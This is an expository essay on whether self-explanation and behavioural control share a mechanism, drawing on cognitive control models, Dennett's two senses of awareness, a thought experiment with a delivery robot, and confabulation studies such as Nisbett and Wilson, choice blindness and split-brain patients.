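# Can the system that explains behaviour be the system that controls it?

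## What would it mean for self-explanation and control to coincide?

People can usually say why they acted, but researchers mostly study control and explanation of behaviour separately. Psychologists and neuroscientists study how a brain starts, sustains, stops and corrects behaviour to meet a goal. Philosophers of mind ask how people come to know the reasons for their own behaviour, and psychologists have tried to measure how often people get those reasons wrong. Whether one system could both control behaviour and explain it falls between these fields. The question now arises for machines too, since some of them produce explanations of their own behaviour.

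Suppose a woman in a meeting gets up and closes the window. A colleague asks why, and she says the traffic was too loud. Her answer is a *self-explanation*, which is a statement, spoken or silent, of why someone did, does or will do something. The processes that produced her answer are her *explaining system*. Her *controlling system* consists of the processes that select, sustain, stop and correct her actions in light of her goals. These processes got her to the window, and they would have stopped her if somebody had objected. They may or may not be the same processes that produced her answer.

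If she had said "I was getting irritated", she would have given an *introspective report*, a statement about her own current or recent mental states. The term applies whether she has some special access to her irritation or worked it out from the way she banged the window shut, as her colleague could have.

*Fidelity* is the degree to which a self-explanation names what caused the behaviour. Suppose she got up because the room had grown cold, and the traffic made no difference. Her answer then has low fidelity, even though the traffic was loud and loud traffic is a good reason to close a window. If she believes her answer, she is also *confabulating*, which means sincerely giving an explanation (or a memory) that is false, or that has no grounds even if it happens to be true.

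### Executive control

Some kinds of control, such as blinking or keeping one's balance, are too basic for anyone to ask the reasons for them. This section concerns a more flexible kind, *executive control*, which many researchers call cognitive control. Badre, in *Brain Networks for Cognitive Control*, describes it as the mechanisms that organise thought and action towards a goal, especially when the behaviour is not well learned or habitual.

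Much of the later work starts from the model in *Attention to Action* (Norman and Shallice, 1980). Its units are schemas, which are stored routines for well-learned actions. A schema stays dormant until something activates it, and it then has a single activation value. When that value passes the schema's threshold, the schema takes control of movement or an internal operation such as a memory search.

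Several influences change the number. A higher-level schema gives its components their starting values, so selecting the schema for driving a car activates the ones for steering, braking and overtaking. The surroundings contribute more the better they match the schema's trigger conditions. Motivation acts slowly, favouring schemas that serve long-term goals. Active schemas also inhibit one another when they need the same resources. A skilled typist writing "very" can move the left index finger to the *v* while the left middle finger is moving to the *e*, but *v* and *r* need the same finger, so one has to wait. Norman and Shallice call this competition contention scheduling. It alone selects schemas in routine behaviour, and Cooper and Shallice later turned it into a working computer model in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*.

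A supervisory attentional mechanism with limited capacity sits above the competition. It monitors what is going on and can only raise or lower activation values, never pick an action directly. When it stops adjusting the values, they return to normal. Norman and Shallice think behaviour needs this mechanism when an action is new, badly learned, dangerous or critical, when someone has to plan, and when a habit has to be held back. They also think it works mainly at the start and end of actions. In experiments where people had to respond to a signal while moving an arm or hand, they responded more slowly near the beginning or end of the movement than in the middle.

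If this is roughly right, the woman at the window may have closed it without supervision, because the noise matched a trigger and no other schema was competing strongly. In that case, her supervisory mechanism has no record of the event her colleague is asking about. If the supervisor did take part, it was still only one influence on the winning schema's activation, along with the triggers, the motives and the state of the competing schemas. "I decided to" would then describe one of several influences, and not necessarily the largest.

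Norman and Shallice base part of their case for a leading model of control on what attention feels like from the inside, which they say is available only through introspection. This is also slightly circular, because the status of introspective reports is itself in question.

### One controller, several or none

The phrase "the controlling system" may be misleading, because researchers disagree about whether there is a single controller. According to Badre, most researchers think executive control exists but is a family of separate functions. One minority thinks it is a single central system, and another thinks it emerges from interactions between brain networks, none of which has control as its main function.

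The single-system view has one good piece of positive evidence. In 2013, Fedorenko and colleagues scanned people doing easy and hard versions of many tasks, some verbal and some spatial. In every participant, much the same frontal and parietal areas were more active during the hard versions, whatever made them hard. John Duncan and his colleagues call these areas the multiple demand system. But this system appears to contain at least two networks. Badre reports that activity rises and falls together within each network, and that brain damage in one weakens the connections within it while sparing those in the other. What each network contributes is still unclear. Badre also warns that a single controller is often the null hypothesis, so every sloppy experiment that fails to find a difference seems to support it.

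The usual evidence for several functions comes from Miyake and colleagues, who in 2000 gave 137 people nine simple tasks. Three tasks required inhibiting a strong response, three required shifting between tasks, and three required updating memory. The scores fitted best with three moderately correlated factors, suggesting abilities that are related but separate. Cooper (2010), in *Cognitive Control*, questions how much this shows. The analysis assumed that each task draws on only one function. Worse, the standard computer model of the best-known inhibition task contains no such inhibition. In that task, people might see the word "red" in blue ink and have to name the ink colour. The model gets the right answer by boosting the weaker colour-naming pathway until it overrides the reading pathway, which is close to what Norman and Shallice's supervisor does.

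The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the psychologist Alan Allport have gone further and denied that there is any central executive. Dennett objects that the idea puts a "Boss" in the frontal lobes without explaining the Boss's cleverness. Buehler, in *The Central Executive System*, defends the executive as a psychological system that allocates memory and processing by switching, maintaining and inhibiting. He grants Allport that it has no exclusive place in the brain, but points to evidence that the prefrontal cortex modulates activity elsewhere. When experimenters cooled that region in monkeys, activity dropped in a distant visual area and the animals recalled items from working memory less well. This is evidence that something has a controlling role, but it doesn't show that there is only one such thing.

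The mechanism is still unclear. In a May interview, *How Does the Brain Control Itself?* (Isaacs-Thomas, 2026), the neuroscientist Earl Miller proposed that brain waves coordinate the neurons involved. He said the brain makes most of its decisions unconsciously, and he thought consciousness was useful mainly for planning and for overriding decisions.

What "coincide" can mean depends on whether control is distributed. If one central system controls behaviour, the explaining system either is that system or is not. If control is divided among several functions, the two could coincide for some functions and not for others. The processes that held "close the window" in the woman's working memory might also supply her answer to her colleague, while those that kept her from checking her phone on the way might contribute nothing she could report. And if control emerges from the interaction of many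 specialised processes, the explaining system cannot be identical to a single controller, but it could still be one of those processes.

### Content for speech and content for action

Dennett had separated speaking from directing long before the brain-network evidence, in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), a book that grew out of his Oxford thesis, as he recalls in his foreword to Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard's *Content and Consciousness Revisited* (2015). He thought the ordinary word "aware" runs two ideas together, and he proposed a technical term for each. Dennett, in *Brainstorms*, restates them in a reply to critics. In slightly simplified form:

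- *A* is aware₁ that *p* at time *t* if and only if the input to *A*'s "speech center" at *t* has the content *p*.
- *A* is aware₂ that *p* at time *t* if and only if some event inside *A* at *t* has the content *p* and is effective in directing *A*'s current behaviour.

Dennett illustrates the distinction in his thesis, *The Mind and the Brain* (1965), with a pianist who plays Chopin beautifully while thinking about something else. The notes on the page direct his fingers, so he is aware₂ of them but not aware₁ of them. A driver lost in thoughts of home steers round every obstacle but afterwards cannot say what he passed. A seal balancing on a ball is aware₂ of a good deal but aware₁ of nothing, because it has no speech centre. On these definitions, a missile's guidance computer is aware₂ of the missile's trajectory, which Dennett accepts as harmless.

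Dennett thinks that being able to say what we are doing does not itself improve our control, even in cases where it seems to. When a pianist who keeps fumbling a trill starts to attend to his fingers, he can now say what they are doing, and the trill improves. On Dennett's account, it improves because control has moved up to higher levels of the brain, where more stored information is available. Those levels also happen to feed the speech centre, so the ability to report is a by-product. The link between what people can say and what controls their behaviour is real and common, but a brain could have lacked it. At this stage the argument rested on examples and a guess about wiring, with no experiment that could tell a by-product from a cause.

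The definitions also limit what speakers are authorities on. Dennett holds that people cannot be wrong about what they are aware₁ of, apart from slips of the tongue, because being aware₁ of something is being in a position to say it. They can still be wrong about what caused their behaviour. The woman at the window can express the content "the traffic is too loud" flawlessly even though the cold made her act. Michael Arbib, one of the critics, objected that reports sample only part of a person's inner state, and that this part may be unrepresentative. Dennett agreed with both points.

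Dennett did not accept Arbib's replacement, a single notion of awareness built on the focus of attention. He thought it refined the sense of awareness tied to control but lost what is special about a speaker's access to their own mind. Richard Rorty, in a paper reprinted in *Mind, Language, and Metaphilosophy* (2014), agreed that philosophers need two senses of awareness but thought Dennett had drawn the line between them wrongly. Dennett kept the two senses separate, and in *Toward a Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* he built the separation into a flow chart of the mind.

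The same content *p* can satisfy both definitions at once in two ways. A single internal event may both feed the speech centre and direct behaviour, or two unconnected events may carry *p*, one leading to speech and the other to action. From outside, both cases look like a person who knows why she did what she did.

### Four senses, and a robot wired four ways

"Coincide" can therefore mean at least four things:

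- *Same mechanism*: one set of processes both explains and controls.
- *Shared representation*: explanation and control are separate processes that read the same internal state.
- *Mutual influence*: explanations affect later control, and control affects later explanations.
- *Agreement*: the explanation is accurate, whatever produced it.

The same-mechanism sense of "coincide" is the strongest claim about the machinery, while the agreement sense involves no claim about it. The senses can also combine, since two processes may read the same state and influence each other.

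A simple example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a delivery robot turns back partway through a trip across town, and its screen shows "battery low". Its planner compares an estimate of the remaining charge with the charge needed to finish the route, and turns the robot round when the estimate is too low. An engineer could connect the message to the turn in any of four ways.

In the *same mechanism* case, one program in a robot writes a single line, "battery low, return to depot". The motors execute that line and the screen displays it, so the robot has no separate program to report what it is doing.

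In *shared representation*, a register holds the charge estimate. The planner reads it and turns the robot, and a separate reporter reads the same register and composes the message.

In the *mutual influence* case, the reporter has no access to the charge estimate. It writes a reason in a trip log, based on the turn and whatever sensor readings it receives. At the depot, the planner uses the log to choose whether to park in the charging bay, the workshop, or, if the log is empty, a waiting bay.

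In the *agreement* case, the reporter has its own voltmeter and no connection to the planner. It shows "battery low" whenever the voltmeter reads below the level at which the planner would turn back.

On an ordinary day, all four robots turn at the same moment and show the same words. The engineer can interfere in three ways. She can overwrite the charge estimate with a low value while the battery is full. On a trip when the battery really is low, she can leave the estimate alone and change the reason to "wheel damaged", or she can disable only the reporter.

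| Wiring | Charge estimate set falsely low | Reason changed to "wheel damaged" | Reporter disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism | Turns back, shows "battery low" | Drives to the workshop instead | No message and no turn |
| Shared representation | Turns back, shows "battery low" | Turns back and charges as usual | Turns back and charges, no message |
| Mutual influence | Turns back, shows some reason, perhaps a wrong one | Turns back, then parks in the workshop | Turns back, then parks in the waiting bay |
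| Agreement | Turns back, shows nothing | Turns back and charges as usual | Turns back and charges, no message |

The same-mechanism row applies to the system that writes the explanation, which doesn't include the screen. If someone smashes the screen or sticks a label over it, the robot will still turn, but the explaining system is unaffected. Within that system, changing the reason would also change the action, and there is no part whose loss would remove only the explanation.

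No single column distinguishes all four robots. Setting the charge estimate falsely low identifies the agreement robot, because its voltmeter still reads full, but it gives the same result for same mechanism and shared representation. Disabling the reporter distinguishes those two. Changing the reason reveals mutual influence only if the observer waits until the robot parks. Someone who watched only the turn would wrongly conclude that the message does nothing. The closest human counterpart to interfering with the reporter is split-brain surgery, which cuts the main connection between the speaking half of the brain and the other half.

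The false-charge test also distinguishes an explanation's fidelity from its truth about the world. When the battery is full but the estimate of its charge is falsely set low, the shared-representation robot displays "battery low". This message is false about the battery, but it explains the turn about as well as any explanation could, because the low estimate caused the robot to turn round.

A fifth robot could easily mislead an experimenter. Its reporter monitors the wheels and shows "battery low" whenever the robot turns back early, because in this fleet that is nearly always the reason. The message usually matches the real cause, but the reporter infers it from behaviour, without access to the planner. It still passes the false-charge test, because when the engineer lowers the charge estimate, the robot turns back and the right message appears. To detect the problem, she has to make the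 robot turn back for a rarer reason, such as a recall order from the depot. A reporter that reads the planner's internal states will then show "recalled", while this one will still show "battery low".

Without the engineer, an observer sees only the robot's turns and messages. The robot whose reporter has its own voltmeter can run for a year without sending a wrong message, even though its reporter is not connected to its planner. So accuracy alone does not show that the two share a mechanism. Accuracy is stronger evidence when the causes are unusual enough that an outsider with the same public information would guess wrong. That rules out a reporter that only watches the wheels, but not one with its own voltmeter.

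An incorrect explanation does not by itself show that explanation and control are separate. Suppose the same-mechanism robot weighs motor temperature along with charge, but its message has room for only one reason, which the programmer set to "battery low". On a hot afternoon, the robot turns back because of the heat, but the screen shows "battery low". The same process produced both the turn and the wrong message. The shared-representation robot can make the same kind of mistake if its reporter reads the right register but selects the wrong words.

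## How accurately do people explain their own behaviour?

To measure how accurate an explanation is, a researcher must find out what caused the behaviour without relying on what the person says. Experimenters can change one thing in a situation and compare how different groups behave. They can also record many choices by one person and calculate which features of the options influenced those choices. An accurate explanation shows only that it matches the cause, not how the person arrived at it, so some studies also test whether a well-informed outsider could have given the same explanation.

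### Causes that people overlook

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes that lead from a stimulus to a response, such as a judgement, a choice or a solution to a problem. They accepted that people know plenty about what is in their own minds, such as what they are attending to and what they plan to do.

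One of their examples is an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a laboratory and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords hung too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People soon found easy solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension lead, and each time Maier asked for a different one. When they had been stuck for several minutes, he wandered past and casually set one of the cords swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it while holding the other.

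Maier then asked how the idea had come to them. Answers like "It just dawned on me" were common, though one psychology professor described images of monkeys swinging from trees. When Maier kept questioning them, slightly fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Even they may not have remembered the hint helping them. Before the real hint, Maier had shown some people a useless one, twirling a weight on a cord, which helped nobody. All of these people credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had played any part.

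Nisbett and Wilson also ran small experiments of their own in shops, where they posed as market researchers and asked passers-by to pick the best of four articles of clothing. One group of 378 people judged four different nightgowns, and another of 52 judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The researchers had tried and failed to vary the smell of the clothes, but they found by accident that people favoured whatever lay on the right. With the stockings, the right-most pair beat the left-most by almost four to one. No one mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer suggested it, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

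The shoppers were wrong about the stockings, since all four pairs were the same, but it is less clear whether they were wrong about the cause of their choice. Suppose the right-hand pair's knit seemed finer to a shopper because she examined that pair last, and she chose it for its knit. If she said the knit was finer, she would be giving the immediate cause of her choice but missing the earlier one, the order in which she examined the pairs. The delivery robot with a falsely low charge estimate was in the same position. Nisbett and Wilson partly concede this, saying that the stimuli they varied may often have been necessary but not sufficient for a response, so people may have been right to call something else more important.

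People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. In another of the studies, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a graphic description of the baby's filthy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moved readers were, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. In a similar study, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise did not lower their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating.

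These studies do not measure how often people are wrong in general about the causes of their behaviour, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also report that their own predictions about which stimuli would influence participants were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller in 1978, and Peter White in 1980, criticised the design because each participant saw only one version of the situation. The effect of position shows up only in the combined choices of many shoppers, which no single shopper sees. This is a fair reason not to expect people to work out the effect for themselves. It has less force against the claim about direct access, since a shopper who could observe how she came to choose would not need to know what other shoppers chose.

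*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) raises a different problem: participants may give the answer they think the experimenter expects. In the film study, the experimenter apologised for the poor viewing conditions before asking participants whether these had affected their ratings, which could encourage them to say yes. Nisbett and Wilson had acknowledged this possibility, and also that shoppers might deny the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

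### Why it matters that outsiders give the same reasons

The more important evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* comes from people who did not take part in the experiments it discusses. Bibb Latané and John Darley had found that the more witnesses there are to an emergency, the less likely any one of them is to help. However the experimenters phrased the question, participants insisted that the other people present had not influenced them. People who had only heard the experiments described also said that the presence of others would make no difference.

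Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this match more carefully. They asked women to read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. Five facts varied between readers: whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and would be meeting the reader later. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and then said how each fact had influenced each judgement. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how much someone's attractiveness would affect how much they liked her.

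The table gives the correlations. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgement | Readers' reports with observers' guesses | Readers' reports with the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers had made the judgements and the observers had not, yet they gave much the same answers. Their shared mistakes are the most telling part, because people who give the same correct answers may each know the real causes, but people who make the same odd mistakes probably relied on the same source. Nisbett and Wilson think this source is a stock of everyday theories about what causes what. On their account, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there has asked himself why people enjoy parties,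 and at most has then checked his memory to make sure that nobody he strongly disliked was there.

If so, people are like the robot whose reporter watches only the wheels. Peter Carruthers later built a general theory of self-knowledge around this kind of self-interpretation. Nisbett and Wilson also concluded that experimenters should count a report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. The readers' score of 0.94 for intelligence fails this test, because the observers scored 0.98.

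The rule is a good one, but failing it proves less than Nisbett and Wilson suggest. Someone with access to her reasons and someone with a sound theory of human nature will often give the same answer, and *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* criticises the use of that similarity as evidence against access. Each correlation in the table also compares only five pairs of averages, one for each fact, and averaging hides anything that individual readers knew about themselves. The spilled coffee may have put some readers off and endeared the applicant to others, and even if each reader knew how it had affected her, the averages would not show it. Smith and Miller reanalysed the study and concluded that it contained clear evidence of access. They thought researchers should ask under what conditions people have access, rather than whether they have it.

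### Reports made during the task

Timing may be one such condition. Nisbett and Wilson questioned people after the event, sometimes within seconds. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who began defending verbal reports as scientific data in 1980, thought that even a short delay could matter, and that the form of the question mattered too.

On their account, people who think aloud say what is in short-term memory, the small store that holds whatever they are attending to. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 might say "sixty, forty-two, a hundred and two", which are the numbers used in the calculation. A minute later she has forgotten some of them, so if the experimenter asks why she did it that way, she has to fill the gaps by inference. When psychologists later checked retrospective reports, they found a good deal of forgetting and invention.

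Nisbett and Wilson wrote that their studies could not show that people are never accurate, and that a real test might mean interrupting a process midway or coaching people in how to observe it. But they would have called "sixty" and "forty-two" intermediate results, not the process itself. An acquaintance of theirs claimed to know exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same, but that doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname.

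This distinction matters less for the relation between explanation and control than it did to them. If the next step of a task uses an intermediate result, that result is one of the causes of what the person does next. Someone who says it aloud is reporting a state that her controlling system also uses, which is evidence that explanation and control share a representation. But thinking aloud does not reveal how one thought leads to another, and it only works for tasks whose steps pass through short-term memory. Closing a window out of habit may have no such steps.

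### Explaining a choice one did not make

Almost thirty years later, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that the article was famous but no experimental programme was continuing its work. Their own group had devised such a programme by then.

In the first experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. On six of the 15 trials, the experimenter then slid what appeared to be the chosen photograph across the table and asked participants why they had chosen it. On three of those six, the experimenter had used a card trick to swap the photographs, so participants explained their choice while holding the face they had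 rejected.

Participants spotted the swap at once on 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Even people who had unlimited time to choose between faces that were not much alike spotted no more than 27% of swaps at once. Counting everyone who said later that they had noticed brought the overall total to no more than 26%. A person who catches one swap starts looking for others, so the researchers also recalculated the rates without the trials that followed a first detection, and got 8.2% at once and 20.4% in all. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's *Digest* that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that some participants noticed but were too polite to say so.

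Three raters compared the reasons people gave for their real choices with the reasons they gave after the photograph they chose was swapped for another, without knowing which were which. The raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Some reasons could only have come from the swapped-in photograph. For example, a man who had picked a blonde woman said he chose her for her dark hair. Others could only have come from the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the face in the new photograph was solemn. Many would have fitted either face.

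Dark hair cannot have caused anyone to choose a blonde, so the experiment showed individual people confabulating, where Nisbett and Wilson could usually show errors only in groups. The wrong photograph arrived after the choice was over, so it had no part in controlling the choice. An explaining system that read only the state behind the choice would have ignored the photograph. Many participants' explanations plainly drew on it, which counts against the same-mechanism sense for these explanations.

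Johansson and colleagues also consider a more radical reading, that if true and false reports sound alike, confabulation might be the norm and truthful reports might be what needs defending. This goes too far, because the question "why did you choose her?" contained a false premise, and participants were holding a photograph that seemed to confirm it. People who accept a false premise in good faith will sound sincere whether or not they can normally tell why they chose something. The result is still unsettling, particularly as later experiments found that the swap can change what people later prefer.

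*A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) repeated the experiment with one change. Each participant was again given three swapped photographs. Two were presented in the usual way, and people missed those swaps about as often as before. The experimenter handed the third back face down and conducted an "elicitation interview" before the participant looked at it. The interviewer helped the participant recall the moment of choosing, asked what she had been seeing, hearing and feeling, and steered her away from general justifications. After the interview, participants detected the swap in 80% of cases.

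This large difference shows that the memory of the original choice had survived and that people could retrieve it. Its cause is harder to identify because the interview and the face-down card were used together. Interviewed participants described their choice before the wrong face could mislead them, and that alone might have protected the memory. Catching a swap also does not show that someone knows her reasons, since she may remember choosing the blonde woman and still be wrong about why. Petitmengin and colleagues agree with Nisbett and Wilson that people are ordinarily unaware of how they decide, but think people can become aware of it through the right mental acts, which an interviewer can prompt.

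### Stated weights and fitted weights

The best evidence for accuracy comes from choices between options with several features, such as homes that differ in size and traffic noise. A researcher can use someone's choices to estimate how much weight they gave each feature, then compare these estimates with the weights the person reports.

Early studies of this kind tested clinical psychologists making diagnoses and stockbrokers assessing shares. A 1971 review by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found serious discrepancies between the weights people said they used and the weights fitted to their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson were struck that almost all the studies had found at least some correspondence, which they attributed to training. A stockbroker can recite how he was taught to weigh a company's earnings without introspecting. They therefore recommended comparing the weights he states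 for himself with those he would state for another stockbroker.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test with a control of this sort. Its five studies had 1,144 participants, from online samples that matched the US population in age, race and gender. In the main task, each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent or between two films, with both options described in a table of nine features. The homes were imaginary, but people in the film study had to watch the trailer of a film they had picked. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not tell them they would have to report it.

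The standard model of such choices gives every option a value,

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

where each x is the option's score on a feature and each w is the weight the person gives that feature. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.715 to her, and one that scores 0.4 and 1.0 is worth 0.5, so she takes the first. Many people simplify. Some look at a single feature, some count every feature they care about equally, and some note which option is better on each feature without considering by how much. Morris and colleagues fitted the full model and combinations of these shortcuts to each person's choices. Only 40% of people used the full model, which earlier researchers had assumed that everyone used. Those researchers may therefore have marked some accurate reports as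 wrong.

For each participant, the researchers then correlated the nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. The average correlation was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

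The researchers showed other participants all the choices that one of the original participants had made, and paid them according to how accurately they identified that person's weights and method. These observers averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The people who had made the choices did much better, which passes the test that Nisbett and Wilson had set for awareness. Their accuracy also surprised specialists. When Morris and colleagues described the homes study to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

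Participants might still have been more accurate than the observers without introspecting, because they already knew their own tastes. Morris and colleagues think this cannot be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they judged. A participant may also have decided early on to take the larger home and then remembered that decision.

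Nisbett and Wilson would call this knowledge of an intention, but if an intention guides a hundred choices and the person then draws on it to report them, controlling and explaining the behaviour share a representation.

To confirm that, someone would have to interfere with the choice process and see whether people's reports change to match. Morris and colleagues suggest using subtle visual cues, which are known to shift choices of this kind in ways participants would find hard to predict. This test is the counterpart of making the robot turn back for a rare reason. Their task may also have made accurate reports easier, since it listed every feature by name in a table, and few real choices are presented that way.

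Other recent results are less encouraging. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) asked people to choose between imaginary high schools and then say what percentage of their decisions had depended on each feature. In the first of four studies, 191 people each made 14 choices among sets of three schools with seven features. The weights they stated correlated at 0.52 on average with the weights fitted to their choices, and the averages across the four studies ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. Cash and Oppenheimer conclude that participants did not know their own weights. However, the measurement is so noisy that simulated choosers who applied the stated weights exactly reached a correlation of only 0.79, so 0.52 looks like partial knowledge.

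The two teams also measured accuracy differently. Morris and colleagues tested whether the features each person called important were the ones that influenced her. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on each feature, to see whether those who claimed to rely on it most actually did. A person may know that graduation rates mattered more to her than test scores without knowing whether they matter more to her than to other people.

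Farber (2026), a student thesis on food choice, reports the lowest accuracy. Only 12.9% of 471 people correctly named the feature with the largest estimated weight in their choices. Guessing at random among the nine features would give about 11%. But each person made only 27 choices, which is little data for estimating nine weights. Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed they needed many.

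### Questions people answer well and badly

People explain their own behaviour well when the cause is prominent and plausible and there are few other plausible causes. If a stranger punches a man, the man can say why he dislikes the stranger. People also explain their behaviour well when their culture or profession has explicit rules for it. Nisbett and Wilson expect university admissions officers to know roughly how they weigh an application, and mechanics to know how they tell an ignition fault from a carburettor fault, although an outsider who had learned the same rules could explain these judgements as well. People have the clearest advantage over outsiders in knowing what they were attending to or trying to do, and the results for homes and films fit this.

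People are poor at explaining how they reach judgements. They rarely suspect that they were influenced by the order in which they saw things, or by the contrast with whatever they saw just before. They overlook things that didn't happen, such as the friendly remarks an acquaintance never makes, and they have few words for the posture and tone of voice that affect their view of someone. They also expect large effects to have large causes. For example, insomniacs whom Nisbett and Michael Storms interviewed blamed stress or chronic anxiety, and overlooked overheated bedrooms and smoking before bed. People's explanations are even less accurate after a delay, because they forget the real influences and fall back on stock explanations.

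People can also fail to notice that they have changed their minds. In 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded high-school students' opinions on busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, they put the students into small groups with a well-prepared confederate who argued against the group's view. Most of the students who had favoured busing ended up opposing it. The experimenters then asked the students to recall their original opinions and reminded them that their answers could be checked. On average, the students who had favoured busing remembered having opposed it, and nobody said that the discussion had changed their mind.

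## What happens to explanation and control after brain damage and in early childhood?

The experiments on homes, films and photographs compared what healthy people said with what they chose. Brain injury and surgery allow a stricter test. If the same processes explain and control behaviour, as in the same-mechanism robot, no damage should remove either the explanation or the action while sparing the other.

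### The shovel and the chicken shed

The corpus callosum is the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Since 1940, surgeons have occasionally cut it in people whose epilepsy has not responded to any other treatment, to stop seizures spreading from one side to the other. Michael Gazzaniga, who has studied these "split-brain" patients since the 1960s, writes in Scientific American's *Spheres of Influence* that most of them had 60 to 70% fewer seizures and most noticed no change in their minds.

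The effects appear when an experimenter sends information to only one hemisphere. Each hemisphere receives visual information from the opposite side of the point a person is looking at, and controls the fingers of the opposite hand. In most people, only the left hemisphere produces speech. To reach one hemisphere, the experimenter has the patient look at a dot and flashes a picture to one side of it, too briefly for the eyes to move. If the picture appears on the left, the patient typically claims to have seen nothing, yet can point to a matching object with the left hand.

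One of these patients was P.S., a right-handed boy who had the operation in January 1976. He was unusual because his right hemisphere could read and spell, though it could not produce speech. In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) asked him questions aloud with the key word missing, flashed that word to his right hemisphere, and gave him Scrabble letters to spell his answer. When they asked what job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", although in conversation he usually said he would be a draftsman.

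Gazzaniga retells the best-known test of P.S. in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998). Experimenters showed a picture of a chicken's claw to the boy's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. He then chose from a row of pictures in full view, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left, both sensible choices. When asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

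The snow had caused the left hand's choice, but the hemisphere that produced the answer had no information about the snow. So the first half of his answer named the real cause, the second half was a confabulation, and he gave both with the same ease.

Other tests gave similar results. When the experimenters flashed a command to laugh to one patient's right hemisphere, she laughed and explained, "You guys are so funny!" *A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism* (Marinsek and Gazzaniga, 2016) describes a patient who stood up in response to a hidden command and said he was thirsty and wanted a drink. In *A little history goes a long way*, he explains that he stood up because he needed to stretch.

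Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux called the process behind such answers *the interpreter*. In Gazzaniga's theory, a system in the left hemisphere uses whatever information reaches it, including the sight of the person's own behaviour, to build a causal story that fits. He thinks everyone has this system, and that its stories may be why people feel like a single agent in control of what they do. Marinsek and Gazzaniga point out that "the left hemisphere" is shorthand for the whole patient minus the disconnected right hemisphere, although researchers often write as though each hemisphere were a person.

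If the theory is right, people explain themselves much as Nisbett and Wilson supposed, by inference from what they can observe. But the interpreter may also help to control behaviour. Gazzaniga describes a guessing game in which a light appears at the top of a screen 80% of the time, in random order. The best strategy is to guess "top" every time, which is right 80% of the time. People instead look for a pattern and guess "top" on about 80% of trials, which makes them right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). In split-brain patients, the left hemisphere looks for a pattern too, while the right hemisphere sticks to the best strategy. When experimenters ask about the left hemisphere's guesses, the patient always gives a theory about the sequence. If those theories guide the guesses, the interpreter is helping to control the behaviour it explains. The shovel test could not have shown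 this, because there the explanation came after an action that the other hemisphere had controlled.

Gazzaniga overstates his case when he writes that the left hemisphere will not say "I don't know". A patient known as Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" went to his right hemisphere, and his comments showed that he did not know why.

### How much the surgery explains

Only about ten split-brain patients have been tested thoroughly, and Gazzaniga concedes that the first three were unusual. P.S. was even more unusual. His seizures began in his left temporal lobe when he was about two, and LeDoux and colleagues warn that his case shows what can exist in a right hemisphere, rather than what normally does.

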